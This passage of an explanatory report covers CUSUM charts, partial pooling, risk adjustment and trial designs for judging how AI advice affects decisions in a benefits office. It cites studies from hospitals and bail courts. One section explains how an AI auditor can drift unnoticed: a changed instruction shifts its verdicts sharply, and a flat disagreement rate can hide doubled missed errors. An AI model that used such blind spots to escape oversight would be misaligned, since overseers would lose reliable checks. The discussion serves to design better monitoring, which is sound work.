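With a threshold of 3, there is no alarm yet, although the officer has missed half the claims. Two more misses in a row would bring the total to 3.152 and trigger the alarm. One miss cancels about 2.7 catches, so the total tends to climb only when the miss rate is above 27%.

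A higher threshold reduces false alarms but delays the detection of a real change. *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts* (Steiner, Cook and colleagues, 2000) describes how to choose the threshold from the average run length, which is the average number of cases before an alarm. In the office's example, with a total that starts at zero, a threshold of 3 gives an alarm after about 39 cases on average if the miss rate has risen to 35%. If the rate is still 20%, a false alarm occurs about every 430 cases. Lowering the threshold to 2 would cut the delay to about 23 cases, but false alarms would occur about every 125 cases. An office can rarely get the exact interval between false alarms that it wants, because the total moves in jumps. *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown* (2012) describes setting the threshold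 by approximation or simulation and accepting the nearest available value.

Sibanda and Sibanda (2007) faced the same choice with much rarer events. In *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, they applied the method to past maternity records from a Bristol hospital, looking for a 50% rise in the odds that a newborn would be in poor condition five minutes after birth. For first-time mothers, the normal rate was 0.6%. The lower of two thresholds took an average of 710 births to detect such a rise and gave a false alarm every 1,730 births on average. The higher threshold raised these figures to 1,300 and 4,420. The researchers chose the lower one because they considered a missed decline worse than an unnecessary investigation. A benefits office monitoring wrong denials might also choose a lower threshold, but it would then have to find time to investigate more false alarms.

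A CUSUM also works for the monthly audit. If the office set one to detect a rise from 6% to 9%, with a threshold that made false alarms about as rare as on the control chart, it would detect the rise after about 780 audited claims, which takes three months instead of five. Woodall and Steiner, in *Debate*, warn that grouping surgical results over time can delay detection, and recommend a chart that the hospital updates after every case.

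### One officer or the whole team

An average delay of 39 cases means nine months for an officer who gets one planted claim a week, and more than three years for one who gets one a month. To detect one officer's decline within two months, the office would have to give each of its 20 officers about 20 planted claims a month, or nearly 400 in total, on top of 1,000 real ones.

The officers as a group reach 39 cases much sooner. They review 20 planted claims a month between them, so a single chart for the team would detect a rise in everybody's miss rate from 20% to 35% in about two months. Such a rise might come from something that affects the whole office, such as a backlog or a more persuasive screen design. But the team chart would barely register a change in one officer. If one officer in 20 starts to miss 35% and the others stay at 20%, the team's miss rate rises only to 20.75%.

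Hospitals face the same problem. In *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care*, Hubig, Lack and Mansmann (2020) simulated CUSUMs for German hospitals, the smallest of which had about seven relevant patients a year. If the normal risk of a complication is 1.25%, such a hospital has a 92% chance of seeing none in a year, and still an 84% chance if the odds double. No threshold can reliably distinguish the two situations within a year, because both usually produce a record with no complications.

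Individual charts are more practical when each person has many cases and bad outcomes are fairly common. Cordier, Prieur and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, charted 45 surgeons in Lyon, whose patients had a major adverse event in 19% of operations. One surgeon's chart gave five alarms in 145 operations, two for deterioration and three for improvement. Each alarm reflected a difference of only two or three events from the expected number, and over the whole period the surgeon had 2.5 fewer events than expected. The researchers noticed that two of the improvements began around the surgeon's return from holiday. Rest may have had a real effect, but they looked for an explanation after seeing the alarms, and with so few events the timing could easily be a coincidence.

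The office should therefore rely on the team chart to raise alarms. If a wrong decision by one person could do severe harm, planting enough cases to monitor individuals may be worthwhile, but the office should work out the cost before promising it.

### Partial pooling

The office may still want the best available estimate of each officer's miss rate. Suppose one officer has missed 6 of 12 planted claims, while the team's rate is 20%. The officer's own rate of 50% could be far off by chance because it is based on only 12 claims, but using the team's rate for everyone would ignore real differences between officers.

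Partial pooling is a compromise that estimates each person's rate with help from the group. One simple version adds imaginary claims, with the team's miss rate, to every officer's record. The number to add depends on how much officers really differ:

Imaginary claims = team rate × (1 − team rate) ÷ variance between officers' true rates − 1

If true miss rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, this is 0.20 × 0.80 ÷ 0.01 − 1, or 15 claims. At the team's rate, 3 of those would be misses. The officer's estimate becomes (6 + 3) ÷ (12 + 15), or 33%. A colleague who missed none of 12 gets 3 ÷ 27, or 11%, instead of 0%, which is probably partly due to luck.

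An officer's own record counts for more as it grows. An officer who missed 24 of 48 claims would have an estimated miss rate of 43%. If officers hardly differed, the formula would add many more imaginary claims and every estimate would be close to 20%.

The method pulls the estimates for the few officers who are much worse than the rest towards the average, so the office takes longer to recognise the problem. It also assumes that the officers belong in one group. A specialist in self-employment claims should be grouped with other specialists, or the method will pull their estimate towards a rate that doesn't apply to their work. With only 20 officers, the variance between them is uncertain, so the office should check whether its conclusions change when it doubles or halves that figure.

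### Risk adjustment

A chart can also rise because the case mix has changed, even when officers are working no worse than before. Risk adjustment removes this effect by comparing each case's outcome with the error rate expected for that type of case. In January, officers made errors on 2% of simple claims and 22% of awkward ones. At those rates, a month with 700 simple and 300 awkward claims would produce 14 + 66 = 80 errors, so an office that makes 80 is doing as well as it did in January.

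In a risk-adjusted CUSUM, the score depends on the type of case. Steiner and colleagues define the change to detect as a multiple, R, of the odds of a bad result, where the odds are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If p is the expected error rate for a case, a wrong decision scores ln(R ÷ (1 − p + Rp)) and a right one scores ln(1 ÷ (1 − p + Rp)). To detect a doubling of the odds, the office would use these scores:

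| Type of claim | Expected error rate | Wrong decision | Right decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 2% | +0.673 | −0.020 |
| Awkward | 22% | +0.494 | −0.199 |

Nearly everyone decides simple claims correctly, so an error on one is more surprising and counts for more, while a correct decision counts for almost nothing.

Steiner and colleagues tested the method on 6,994 heart operations at one British centre between 1992 and 1998. The death rate within 30 days was 6.6%, but patients' estimated risks before surgery ranged from 2.5% to 86%. Charts that were not adjusted for these risks signalled that trainee surgeons, with a death rate of 2.5%, were doing better than their colleagues and that one experienced surgeon was doing worse. Both signals disappeared after risk adjustment, because trainees had been operating on lower-risk patients. Senior surgeons also took over when a trainee's operation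 ran into serious trouble, and the case then counted as the senior surgeon's. The benefits office would create the same distortion if it credited an officer's hardest claims to the supervisor who finished them.

Risk adjustment works only if the expected rates are sound. Steiner and colleagues warn that surgeons could exaggerate how ill their patients were, knowingly or not, and so always appear to do better than predicted. In the office, a claim's type should come from facts in the file, such as irregular self-employment, not from the officer's opinion of how hard it was. The office should also keep the expected rates fixed while it monitors. If it recalculated them every month from recent results, they would shift along with a slow decline and hide it.

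Changes in record-keeping can also make a measure misleading. Mohammed and Stevens (2013), in *A Simple Insightful Approach to Investigating a Hospital Standardised Mortality Ratio*, investigated an English hospital trust whose ratio of actual to expected deaths, multiplied by 100, rose from 99 to 118 in a year. They plotted actual and expected deaths separately and found that actual deaths had been stable while expected deaths had fallen. At the hospital with the largest rise, staff had been recording fewer additional illnesses for each patient. This made the patients look healthier on paper, but other evidence, such as their ages and lengths of stay, didn't suggest that they were. The researchers could not say how much of the rise this explained, but a manager who saw only the ratio would have looked first for poor care.

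Where no reliable risk model exists, an office can chart simple and difficult claims separately. Sibanda and Sibanda charted first-time mothers separately from other mothers after their model fitted poorly. Each chart then has fewer cases, so it detects changes more slowly, and more charts produce more false alarms.

### False alarms on many charts

A false alarm every 430 cases means one about every eight years for an officer who gets one planted claim a week. But with 20 officers on separate charts, the office can expect two or three a year. False alarms add up in the same way on monthly control charts. If managers track five measures for each officer, they have 100 charts, and about one point will fall outside limits of three standard deviations by chance every four months. With limits at two standard deviations, about five points will do so every month.

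Hubig and colleagues applied CUSUMs to Bavarian hospitals' results for 2017, setting each chart to have a 5% chance of a false alarm during the year. Of 261 charts, 34 gave an alarm. If every hospital had been performing normally, about 13 would still have given one. The 34 alarms are clearly more than chance would produce, but up to about a third of them may have been false, and the charts can't show which.

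England's national system for monitoring hospital deaths uses a much stricter setting, a 0.1% chance of a false alarm over 12 months. It needs this because it covers 122 groups of diagnoses and procedures at about 150 hospital trusts. Even at that setting, chance alone could produce up to 19 alerts a year. *National hospital mortality surveillance system* (Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2018) reports 860 alerts between April 2007 and October 2016, or about 90 a year, so most were probably not due to chance.

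Stricter alarm settings lengthen the delay in detecting a real change, so the benefits office should first cut the number of charts. It could choose two or three measures in advance for formal alarms, such as the audited error rate and the team's miss rate on planted claims, and use the rest only as background. Simultaneous alarms on several charts aren't independent confirmation if the charts use the same cases. For example, an officer's override rate and rate of correct overrides will often move together.

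### Charting disagreement with an AI auditor

An office that uses an AI model to re-decide claims can also track how often human auditors disagree with it. In *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (November 2026) proposed charting this kind of disagreement in medicine, where hospitals have begun to use AI judges to grade text written by another AI because clinicians can't read it all. Clinicians would review a random sample of cases without seeing the judge's verdict, and a risk-adjusted CUSUM or similar sequential test would track how often they disagreed with it.

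An alarm could mean that the judge, the AI it grades or the cases have changed. To help tell these apart, Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend having the judge re-score anchor cases that clinicians have already labelled. Anchor cases can't show whether the judge still grades new kinds of case well, so clinicians also have to keep reviewing fresh ones. Small changes to a judge can have large effects. In one audit the researchers cite, changing a judge's instruction raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%.

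Nobody has tested the proposed chart in practice. The total rate of disagreement can also stay the same despite a serious change. Suppose that in 100 audited claims, an AI auditor passes 5 wrong decisions and flags 5 right ones. After an update, it passes 10 wrong decisions and flags no right ones. Disagreement is 10% both times, so the chart stays flat while the number of missed errors doubles. The office would do better to chart missed errors and false flags separately.

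### What to check after an alarm

An alarm shows that the figures have probably changed, but not why. Mohammed and Stevens describe a pyramid model of investigation from Queensland, Australia. Investigators start at the base, with questions about the data, and move up towards the quality of care only if the evidence justifies it. This caution is justified because a high death rate can have an innocent explanation. After the crimes of Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who murdered patients, an analysis found eleven other doctors with similarly high death rates. Further investigation showed that the proportion of their patients who died in nursing homes explained the rates.

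The benefits office can follow a similar order, starting with checks that are quick and can be done without blaming anyone. If these checks fail, the later ones will be meaningless.

| Order | What may have changed | Record that settles it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recording | The audit trail compared with the payments system's count, the log of how the computer drew the sample, the labels on planted claims, and the rules in force |
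| 2 | Auditors | Anchor cases, and claims that two auditors decided separately |
| 3 | Case mix | The type of each claim, taken from the saved file, and the number of errors expected for that mix |
| 4 | The AI | The log of model versions and settings, and the AI's accuracy on the re-decided claims |
| 5 | Workload | Claims per officer per day, time spent after seeing the advice, and documents opened |
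| 6 | Officers | Initial judgments, and results on planted claims with and without advice |

Suppose June's random sample of 250 claims contains 28 errors, one more than the 27 that set off the alarm. The office checks the sampling log and finds that 3 of them were planted claims that should not have been in the sample, which leaves 25. The auditors' answers on the anchor cases haven't changed, so a stricter auditor is an unlikely explanation. But 30% of the sampled claims were awkward, compared with the usual 20%, so the office should have expected about 20 errors instead of 15. Chance could easily produce a difference of 5. If the office had begun by interviewing its officers, it might have retrained people who were working as well as before.

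Finding a fault in the records doesn't rule out other faults. Cecil and colleagues examined 154 hospital alerts that England's care regulator had followed up. Hospitals found problems with the coding of patients' records in 77, and in 55 of those they also found care that could be better. Across all 154 alerts, they found such care in 69%, and in 25% they thought the failings might have affected patients. These figures show that an office should keep looking if the first explanation is too small to account for the alert. They can't be used to judge how well the alerts pick out poor hospitals, because nobody reviewed a comparison group without alerts, and staff who know that patients died tend to find fault.

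Claimants also should not have to wait for the investigation to finish. At the English hospitals, investigations that included a review of patients' notes took a median of 364 days. If the alarm concerns wrong denials, a second officer can check every denial in the meantime, without seeing the AI's advice.

If the first five checks don't explain a rise, the office can look for judgment drift among its officers. Less accurate initial judgments on comparable claims point to a loss of skill, and a higher switch fraction when the advice is wrong points to greater reliance on the AI. A shift from wrong approvals to wrong denials on similar planted claims suggests a change in standards. These patterns help identify what has changed, but proving why requires a comparison with people or periods that the suspected cause didn't affect.

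Once the office has dealt with the cause, it resets the CUSUM to zero. Hubig and colleagues point out that this makes sense only if somebody has fixed the problem. If the office isn't sure, it can restart the total partway to the threshold, so that a continuing decline sets off the next alarm sooner.

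## Separating the effect of AI from other changes

An office's error rate can rise by half even though every officer decides as well as before, if complex cases become a larger share of the work. Suppose the benefits office sorts claims by how many sources of income the claimant reports. In January, 80% of claims are simple, with one source at most, and officers get 3% of them wrong. The other 20% are complex, with several sources, and officers get 18% of those wrong. The overall error rate is 0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 18%, or 6%. By October, 60% of claims are simple and 40% are complex. The error rate for each type hasn't changed, but the overall rate is now 0.6 × 3% + 0.4 × 18%, or 9%. If the office had updated its AI in the spring, a manager might easily blame the update for the increase.

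### Case mix and performance

An office that records the type of each claim can divide a change in its error rate into two parts, adding up each part over all types of claim:

Case-mix part = (new share − old share) × old error rate

Performance part = new share × (new error rate − old error rate)

In the example above, the case-mix part is −20% × 3% + 20% × 18%, or 3 points, and the performance part is zero. Suppose instead that officers had also become slightly worse at complex claims by October:

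| Type of claim | Share, January to October | Error rate, January to October | Case-mix part | Performance part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 80% to 60% | 3% to 3% | −0.6 points | 0 points |
| Complex | 20% to 40% | 18% to 20% | +3.6 points | +0.8 points |
| All | | 6% to 9.8% | +3.0 points | +0.8 points |

Most of the rise comes from the claims, but 0.8 points do not and deserve investigation. This split depends on the weights used. With January's shares, the performance part would be only 0.4 points, and the other 0.4 would come from both changes together. The office should choose its weights before it sees the figures.

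The formula fails when the office hasn't recorded what makes claims difficult. Suppose one complex claim in five involves income from abroad, and officers get 30% of these wrong, compared with 15% of other complex claims. The overall error rate for complex claims is then 18%, as seen in January. If the share with foreign income rises to three in five, the rate becomes 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 15%, or 24%. An office that doesn't record where income comes from would count the whole increase as worse performance. It could also miss a real decline in performance if the unrecorded difficulty fell.

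### Other explanations for a change

Staff turnover can change the error rate much as case mix does. If 4 of the 20 officers, with error rates of 4%, retire and the office replaces them with trainees who have error rates of 14%, the overall rate rises by two points although nobody has become worse at the job. A backlog can shorten reviews. A new income limit can make some claims harder and change which decisions count as errors. The supplier may also have replaced the model between January and October, so that officers were using a different AI product in each month.

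The AI can also change which claims reach an officer. Suppose the office lets the software approve 500 of January's 800 simple claims without human review. Officers then decide 300 simple and 200 complex claims, the same 60 to 40 split that gives a 9% error rate. They make 45 errors instead of 60, but a higher share of their decisions are wrong. The software would probably approve the easiest claims, so the remaining simple ones would be harder than average and the officers' error rate would rise further.

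Organisations also tend to change several things when they introduce an AI. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes how Penda Health, a Kenyan clinic operator, gave half of its clinicians a tool that comments on their decisions during visits. Its managers actively promoted the tool, and its developers adjusted the alerts after clinicians complained. They also discovered that slow computer systems were delaying the tool's comments. Comparing the two groups of clinicians therefore measures the combined effect of the tool and the campaign to get clinicians to use it. A clinic that only installed the software might see a smaller effect.

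### Withholding advice at random

The most reliable way to rule out these explanations is to withhold the advice from randomly chosen claims. Claims decided with and without advice in the same weeks are subject to the same rules, backlog and staffing, and their difficulty differs only by chance. The software should still compute and store a recommendation for every claim, so the office can see what advice officers would have received.

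Ben-Michael and colleagues used this design in their trial of bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. The judge could release people on a signature bond, which requires no payment, or require cash bail. Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 943 first-arrest hearings in which the judge didn't see the risk tool's recommendation and 948 in which the judge did. The counts they report give these figures:

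| | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 659 of 943 (69.9%) | 716 of 948 (75.5%) |
| Cash bail when the tool recommended it | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |
| Cash bail when the tool recommended a signature bond | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |
| Cash bail overall | 238 of 943 (25.2%) | 243 of 948 (25.6%) |

Agreement rose by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance. The judge imposed cash bail about as often in both groups but chose somewhat different people for it. Agreement does not measure whether those choices were better, and the missing outcomes make that harder to determine.

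### Why the missing outcomes cancel out

In the trial, a release counted as wrong if the person then missed a court date or committed a crime. Cash bail was wrong if the person would have done neither on a signature bond, but nobody can observe that, because of the selective labels problem. Some people pay their bail and go free, but under different conditions from those of a signature bond.

Random assignment provides a way round this, as it did in the comparison of the strict and lenient teams. Let B be the share of people who would behave well on a signature bond. In each group, B consists of the people who received a signature bond and behaved well (G) and the people who got cash bail unnecessarily (U). So U = B − G. Nobody knows B, but randomisation makes it the same on average in both groups, and it drops out of the difference:

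U with advice − U without advice = (B − G with advice) − (B − G without advice) = G without advice − G with advice

Both terms on the right are observable. For example, a court might record these outcomes:

| For every 1,000 people | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, behaved well | 600 | 610 |
| Signature bond, misbehaved | 150 | 140 |
| Cash bail | 250 | 250 |

If 750 people in each group would have behaved well, 150 got cash bail unnecessarily without advice and 140 with it. If 800 would have, the figures are 200 and 190. Either way, advice prevented 10 unnecessary bail decisions. It also prevented 10 wrong releases, so the judge made 20 fewer errors per 1,000 hearings.

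In the real trial, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in wrong decisions for missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes. Their comparison depends on three assumptions:

- **The assignment is random.** Whether the judge sees the recommendation must be unrelated to the case, and every case must have some chance of each treatment.
- **Advice affects behaviour only through the decision.** If the judge told defendants that a computer had rated them high-risk, this might change how they behaved after release.
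- **Cases don't affect each other.** Seeing a recommendation in one hearing must not change how the judge decides the next one.

Random assignment guarantees only the first. Prosecutors and defence lawyers also saw the recommendations, so some defendants may have heard about them. There is no evidence that this changed anyone's behaviour, but a benefits office could avoid the risk by leaving the AI's recommendation out of its letters to claimants.

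The method also defines a correct decision narrowly, based only on what a person would do if released on a signature bond. If someone would commit a crime with or without cash bail, imposing cash bail counts as correct even though it doesn't prevent the crime.

The same design could work for the benefits office, but the number of claims needed depends on how much the advice reduces errors. In January, initial judgments were wrong on 14% of claims and final decisions on 6%. If officers without advice are also wrong on 14% of claims, auditing about 220 claims in each group would give an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. At 250 audits a month, that would take less than two months. If advice only reduced errors from 8% to 6%, the office would need about 2,550 claims in each group, or about 20 months of audits.

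### The final results in Dane County

Those findings came from interim data, which Ben-Michael and colleagues still used to illustrate their method in the version published in 2025. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results. The researchers randomised hearings from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, then waited two years to see what defendants did.

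The recommendations again had a modest effect on decisions. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for risk of a new crime, 45% received a signature bond when the recommendation was available, compared with 58% when it wasn't. Most of the difference came from more people receiving cash bail of $500 or less. But 28% of defendants in the group with recommendations committed a new crime, compared with 27% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The groups also didn't differ significantly in violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

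They offer two tentative explanations. One is that the tool didn't separate high-risk from low-risk people well. People with high scores for missing court missed it only slightly more often than people with low scores. The other is that cash bail rarely changes behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave on a signature bond but not with cash bail. If so, moving 13 people in every 100 from a signature bond to cash bail would probably change the behaviour of fewer than one. Crime rates are therefore weak evidence of how well the judge predicts who will offend, because they would barely move even if the advice had made those predictions much better. A benefits office is in a better position because approving an ineligible claimant costs money whatever the claimant does next.

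### When the AI has changed the people who use it

Withholding the AI's advice in individual cases can show how the advice affects the decisions of people as they are now, but not how they would have decided if they had never used the AI.

Suppose the officers started using the AI in January and, as described earlier, their final decisions in July were wrong on 18% of claims and their initial judgments on 26%. Suppose also that comparable officers who had never used the AI would perform in July as these officers did in January, and that initial judgments match what officers would decide without advice.

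| Error rate in July | Advice shown | Advice withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Officers who have used the AI since January | 18% | 26% |
| Officers who have never used the AI before | 6% | 14% |

Withholding advice from a random half of claims would not detect the decline in the officers' own judgment, because the same officers decide both halves. In July, the office would find an error rate of 26% without advice and 18% with it. The AI would seem to prevent eight errors in every 100 claims, as it did in January, but the error rate would have been only 14% if the office had never bought the AI.

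Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, define four effects that keep these changes apart:

| Effect | Comparison | In the July example |
|---|---|---|
| Global | Always had advice, compared with never had it | 18% − 14% = 4 points more errors |
| Immediate | Advice for the first time, compared with never | 6% − 14% = 8 points fewer |
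| Habituation | Always had advice, compared with having it for the first time | 18% − 6% = 12 points more |
| Skilling | Advice removed after long use, compared with never | 26% − 14% = 12 points more |

The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. In July, the AI reduces newcomers' errors by 8 points, but months of use add 12 points, which leaves a net harm of 4. The opposite pattern, in which advice first does harm and then helps, would suggest that people need practice before they use the AI on real cases. If the habituation effect is harmful, people may be following the AI too readily or may have begun to ignore it. Wang and Baiocchi suggest interviews to find out which. An office that has officers' initial judgments can also check whether they switch to wrong advice more often or reject correct advice more often.

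Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with this kind of adaptation. Ignoring it can lead a trial to underestimate or overestimate the benefit of AI. In one of their models, people agree with the AI more as they get used to it but lose no skill. If the AI is right 90% of the time and people who always get advice end up agreeing with it 10 percentage points more often, the habit raises their accuracy by 8 points. In a long trial that shows advice on half the cases, people have only half the exposure and gain only 4 points, so the trial underestimates the benefit of full use. In another model, people lose patience with the AI's mistakes and increasingly ignore good advice, and the trial overestimates the benefit.

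The Dane County trial could have understated how much the judge would follow the score if every case had one. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, point out that a single judge saw the score for even-numbered cases and not for odd-numbered ones. A judge who wants to treat everyone consistently might ignore a score that is missing half the time. In one of their models, a judge follows the score only after seeing it in more than a certain share of cases. If that share were 60%, a trial that showed the score in 50% of cases would find no effect, although the judge would follow it once every case had one. The Dane County judge did respond to the recommendations, so this extreme version doesn't fit, but a weaker version might. Earlier researchers found no effect of one case on the next in the trial data, but acknowledged that their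 test might have missed one.

Even a short experiment can have this problem on a small scale. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), clinicians each reviewed four written cases and received AI advice on all but one, which was chosen at random. If the case without advice came last, the clinician had already seen three AI recommendations and might have picked up the AI's approach.

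### Randomising people or offices

To measure the AI's long-run effect, the office needs a comparison group that hasn't been using it. It could give the AI to 10 randomly chosen officers and leave the other 10 without it for a year. Penda's trial randomised clinicians in this way and gave them a month to get used to the tool before its main evaluation. That evaluation lasted seven weeks, from 1 March to 18 April 2025, which is long enough for people to get past their first reactions but short for detecting a loss of skill.

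With so few people, differences between officers matter more than the number of claims. If officers' true error rates have a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, the averages of two random groups of 10 will typically differ by about 1.8 points before anyone uses the AI. A real harm of 4 points would be hard to establish with confidence, even if auditors re-decided every claim. Measuring each officer's unassisted skill before the launch helps the office compare how much officers changed. The best-known colonoscopy study also compared unassisted work before and after clinics adopted AI, but such a comparison can't rule out the effects of other changes over the same period unless some people stay off the AI.

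A delayed start is usually easier to accept than never getting the AI. Wang and Baiocchi extend the delayed start into a stepped double wedge, in which some people always have the AI, some never have it, some gain it at different times, and some begin with it and lose it at different times. With five periods, this gives 10 schedules, so the benefits office could put two officers on each. In the third period, for instance, comparing officers who have just lost the AI with those who have never had it measures the skilling effect.

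Two officers per schedule would give very noisy results, however. In simulations where people gradually agreed with the AI more, the double wedge estimated the global effect more accurately than case-by-case randomisation only with at least about 175 decision-makers when the habit was strong, and about 3,700 when it was weak. Wang and Baiocchi suggest that a trial with few people may do better with two simple groups, although these can't separate the four effects. Several benefits offices could also run a larger trial together. Randomising whole offices would prevent officers with the AI from influencing the colleagues they are compared with, for example by telling them what it tends to recommend.

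### Staggered introduction and difference-in-differences

Many organisations introduce an AI at one site after another for practical reasons, and they can use the timing as a substitute for an experiment. Suppose a northern office adopts an AI in April and its error rate falls from 12% to 7%, while a southern office without AI improves from 13% to 11%. Difference-in-differences subtracts the southern office's change from the northern office's:

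(7% − 12%) − (11% − 13%) = −5 + 2 = −3 points

The AI prevented an estimated three errors in every 100 claims. This estimate relies on the parallel trends assumption, which is that the offices' error rates would have changed by the same amount without the AI, even if they started at different levels. The assumption would fail if managers chose the northern office to receive the AI because it had just had an unusually bad quarter, since its error rate would probably have improved anyway. It would also fail if a new supervisor arrived in the north at the same time as the AI.

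He and colleagues used this approach to study the software developers whose company told them to double their output. Developers adopted AI tools in different months, some before the order, so the researchers compared each developer's output before and after adoption, then subtracted the change over the same months among developers whose AI use stayed the same. Output was flat before adoption and jumped afterwards, which makes it less likely that adopters were already improving. But developers could choose when to start, and someone who adopted AI at the beginning of a busy project would have produced more code anyway. The study also measured output rather than the quality of decisions.

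Different starting dates create a less obvious problem. Suppose the southern office adopts the AI in July and its error rate falls by 3 points. Over the same months, officers in the north, who already use the AI, start to rely on it too much and their error rate rises by 2 points. If the analysis uses the northern office as the comparison, the AI's estimated effect in the south will be −3 − 2 = −5 points. The harm from long use in the north makes the AI look better in the south. *When Less Is More* (2026) warns that standard estimates can mislead when the effect differs between groups that start at different times. Comparing new adopters only with offices that haven't yet adopted the AI avoids this problem, but no comparison is left once every office has it.

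That study examined a firm that had set its employees a target of 200 queries to an AI assistant and later cut it to 100. Branches switched to the lower target in different months, and the researchers used this timing to estimate how the lower target affected AI use and sales. They found no significant initial difference between branches that switched and those that never did (p = 0.49). This is reassuring but doesn't prove that the branches would have followed parallel trends if none had switched.

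Difference-in-differences can also fail when there is no proper "before" period. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* studied software that drafts medical notes in emergency departments. During a pilot, two or three clinicians with the AI completed their notes 8.61 hours sooner on average than 248 colleagues without it. After the full launch, 166 users were 3.55 hours faster than 179 non-users. Because the pilot clinicians already had the AI, their figures aren't a baseline, and the difference-in-differences estimate of +5.06 hours can't be read as it normally would be, as a sign that the launch slowed note completion. The pilot clinicians also wrote only about 205 notes, compared with almost 249,000 in the control group. The estimate was not statistically significant (p = 0.337), which the researchers attribute to this extreme imbalance.

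The case mix can also change when hospitals introduce an AI at different times. *Measuring the Impact of AI on Report-Drafting Efficiency in Chest Computed Tomography* compared 185,044 scans from before and after hospitals introduced an AI, with a control group in both periods. One hospital started earlier than the others, so it supplied a larger share of the patients after the launch. If its doctors were already faster than those at the other hospitals, the average speed would improve even if the AI did nothing. Comparing each hospital with its own earlier results would remove this effect.

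### Interrupted time series

An organisation that introduces an AI everywhere on the same day has no untreated group. It can still project its earlier trend forward and compare the projection with what happened, a method known as interrupted time series. The usual model is:

Error rate = starting level + trend × month + jump after the launch + change in trend × months since the launch

Suppose an office's error rate falls steadily from 9.1% to 8.0% over the 12 months before it introduces an AI, and reaches 6.5% a year later. Errors were already falling by 0.1 percentage points a month, so the rate would have reached 6.8% if that trend had continued. The AI may therefore have contributed only 0.3 points of the reduction, rather than the 1.5 points suggested by a simple before-and-after comparison.

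The method assumes that the old trend would have continued and that nothing else important changed at the same time. Error rates can't fall forever, and if the trend was about to level off, the AI would look less useful than it was. The projection is also imprecise. A year after the launch, a projection from 12 monthly audits of 250 random claims would typically be off by about 2.6 points, far more than the 0.3 points the office is trying to measure. More years of earlier data would help if the rules and the auditors' standards had stayed the same.

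Another event can make a before-and-after comparison unreliable. A memo by Clark-Bernhardt (2019), *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, announced that Dane County would provide the risk tool's assessment for all eligible defendants in custody from 3 January 2020. The Covid-19 pandemic disrupted American courts about two months later. Comparing bail decisions from 2019 and 2020 would therefore make it very hard to separate the effect of wider use from that of the pandemic.

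### Scheduled days without the AI

An office can also switch the AI off at planned times. Deffaa, Pape and colleagues (2026) did this at a university hospital in Leipzig, as described in *Artificial intelligence for pediatric fracture detection*. Between April and September 2025, junior doctors who read children's X-rays outside normal hours had an AI's assessment on every second day. At least two specialists reviewed each X-ray the next day, and the hospital recalled the child if the first diagnosis needed correcting.

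Doctors needed correction in 15 of 262 cases with the AI (5.7%) and 35 of 405 without it (8.6%). The risk with the AI was 0.66 times the risk without it, but the study was too small to settle whether the AI helped. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.37 to 1.19, which is compatible with a large benefit or a small harm. Only one correction in the AI group and eight in the other changed a child's treatment. The researchers doubt that a larger trial would be worth the effort at a hospital like theirs, where specialists soon catch most mistakes.

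Alternating days with and without the AI balances the weekdays. Because a week has an odd number of days, each weekday falls once with the AI and once without it every fortnight. The comparison assumes that the cases and staff are otherwise similar. It would fail if one doctor always worked on the AI days, or if benefits officers saved their difficult claims for those days. People may also take more care when they know they won't have the AI.

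Hard drive failures, an accidental shutdown of servers and a firewall that blocked connections disrupted the Leipzig schedule and left doctors without the AI on about 16 study days. The researchers had planned to count cases from those days in the group without AI. If faults were more common on busy nights, that group would contain more hurried decisions and the AI would look more useful than it was. Leaving each day in its scheduled group would keep the comparison fair but make any effect look smaller. Only 44% of eligible patients took part, so the results may not apply to the others. The hospital also stored the AI's markings alongside the X-rays. If the specialists looked at these markings, they may have been more inclined to agree with a doctor who had followed the AI.

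A doctor on an AI-free day may have used the AI the night before, so this design shares the main weakness of withholding advice case by case. Repeating the AI-free periods helps. If the benefits office switched the AI off for a week in January and again in July, and found error rates of 14% and 26% on comparable claims, it would have evidence that its officers' unassisted work had declined. Comparing days with and without the AI within either month would have shown only the same 8-point benefit. To rule out other causes, the office would still need anchor cases to check its auditors and, ideally, some officers who had never used the AI.

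### The ethics of withholding advice

Withholding the AI's advice to measure its effect harms some people if the advice prevents errors. In January, claims decided without advice would contain about eight more errors per 100 than claims decided with it. At that rate, if five of the 20 officers worked without the AI, their 250 claims a month would contain about 20 more errors, some of them wrong denials.

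The case for withholding AI advice is strongest when nobody knows whether it helps, because giving everyone untested advice is also an experiment, but one without a control group. In the July example, the 250 claimants whose officers had never used the AI would get about 10 fewer wrong decisions than if their officers had used it since January. In Dane County, half of the eligible defendants went without the recommendation for two and a half years, and the final results suggest that it would not have improved their outcomes. But the assignment still affected individuals, because some high-scoring defendants had to pay cash bail when they would have received a signature bond if the judge hadn't seen the recommendation.

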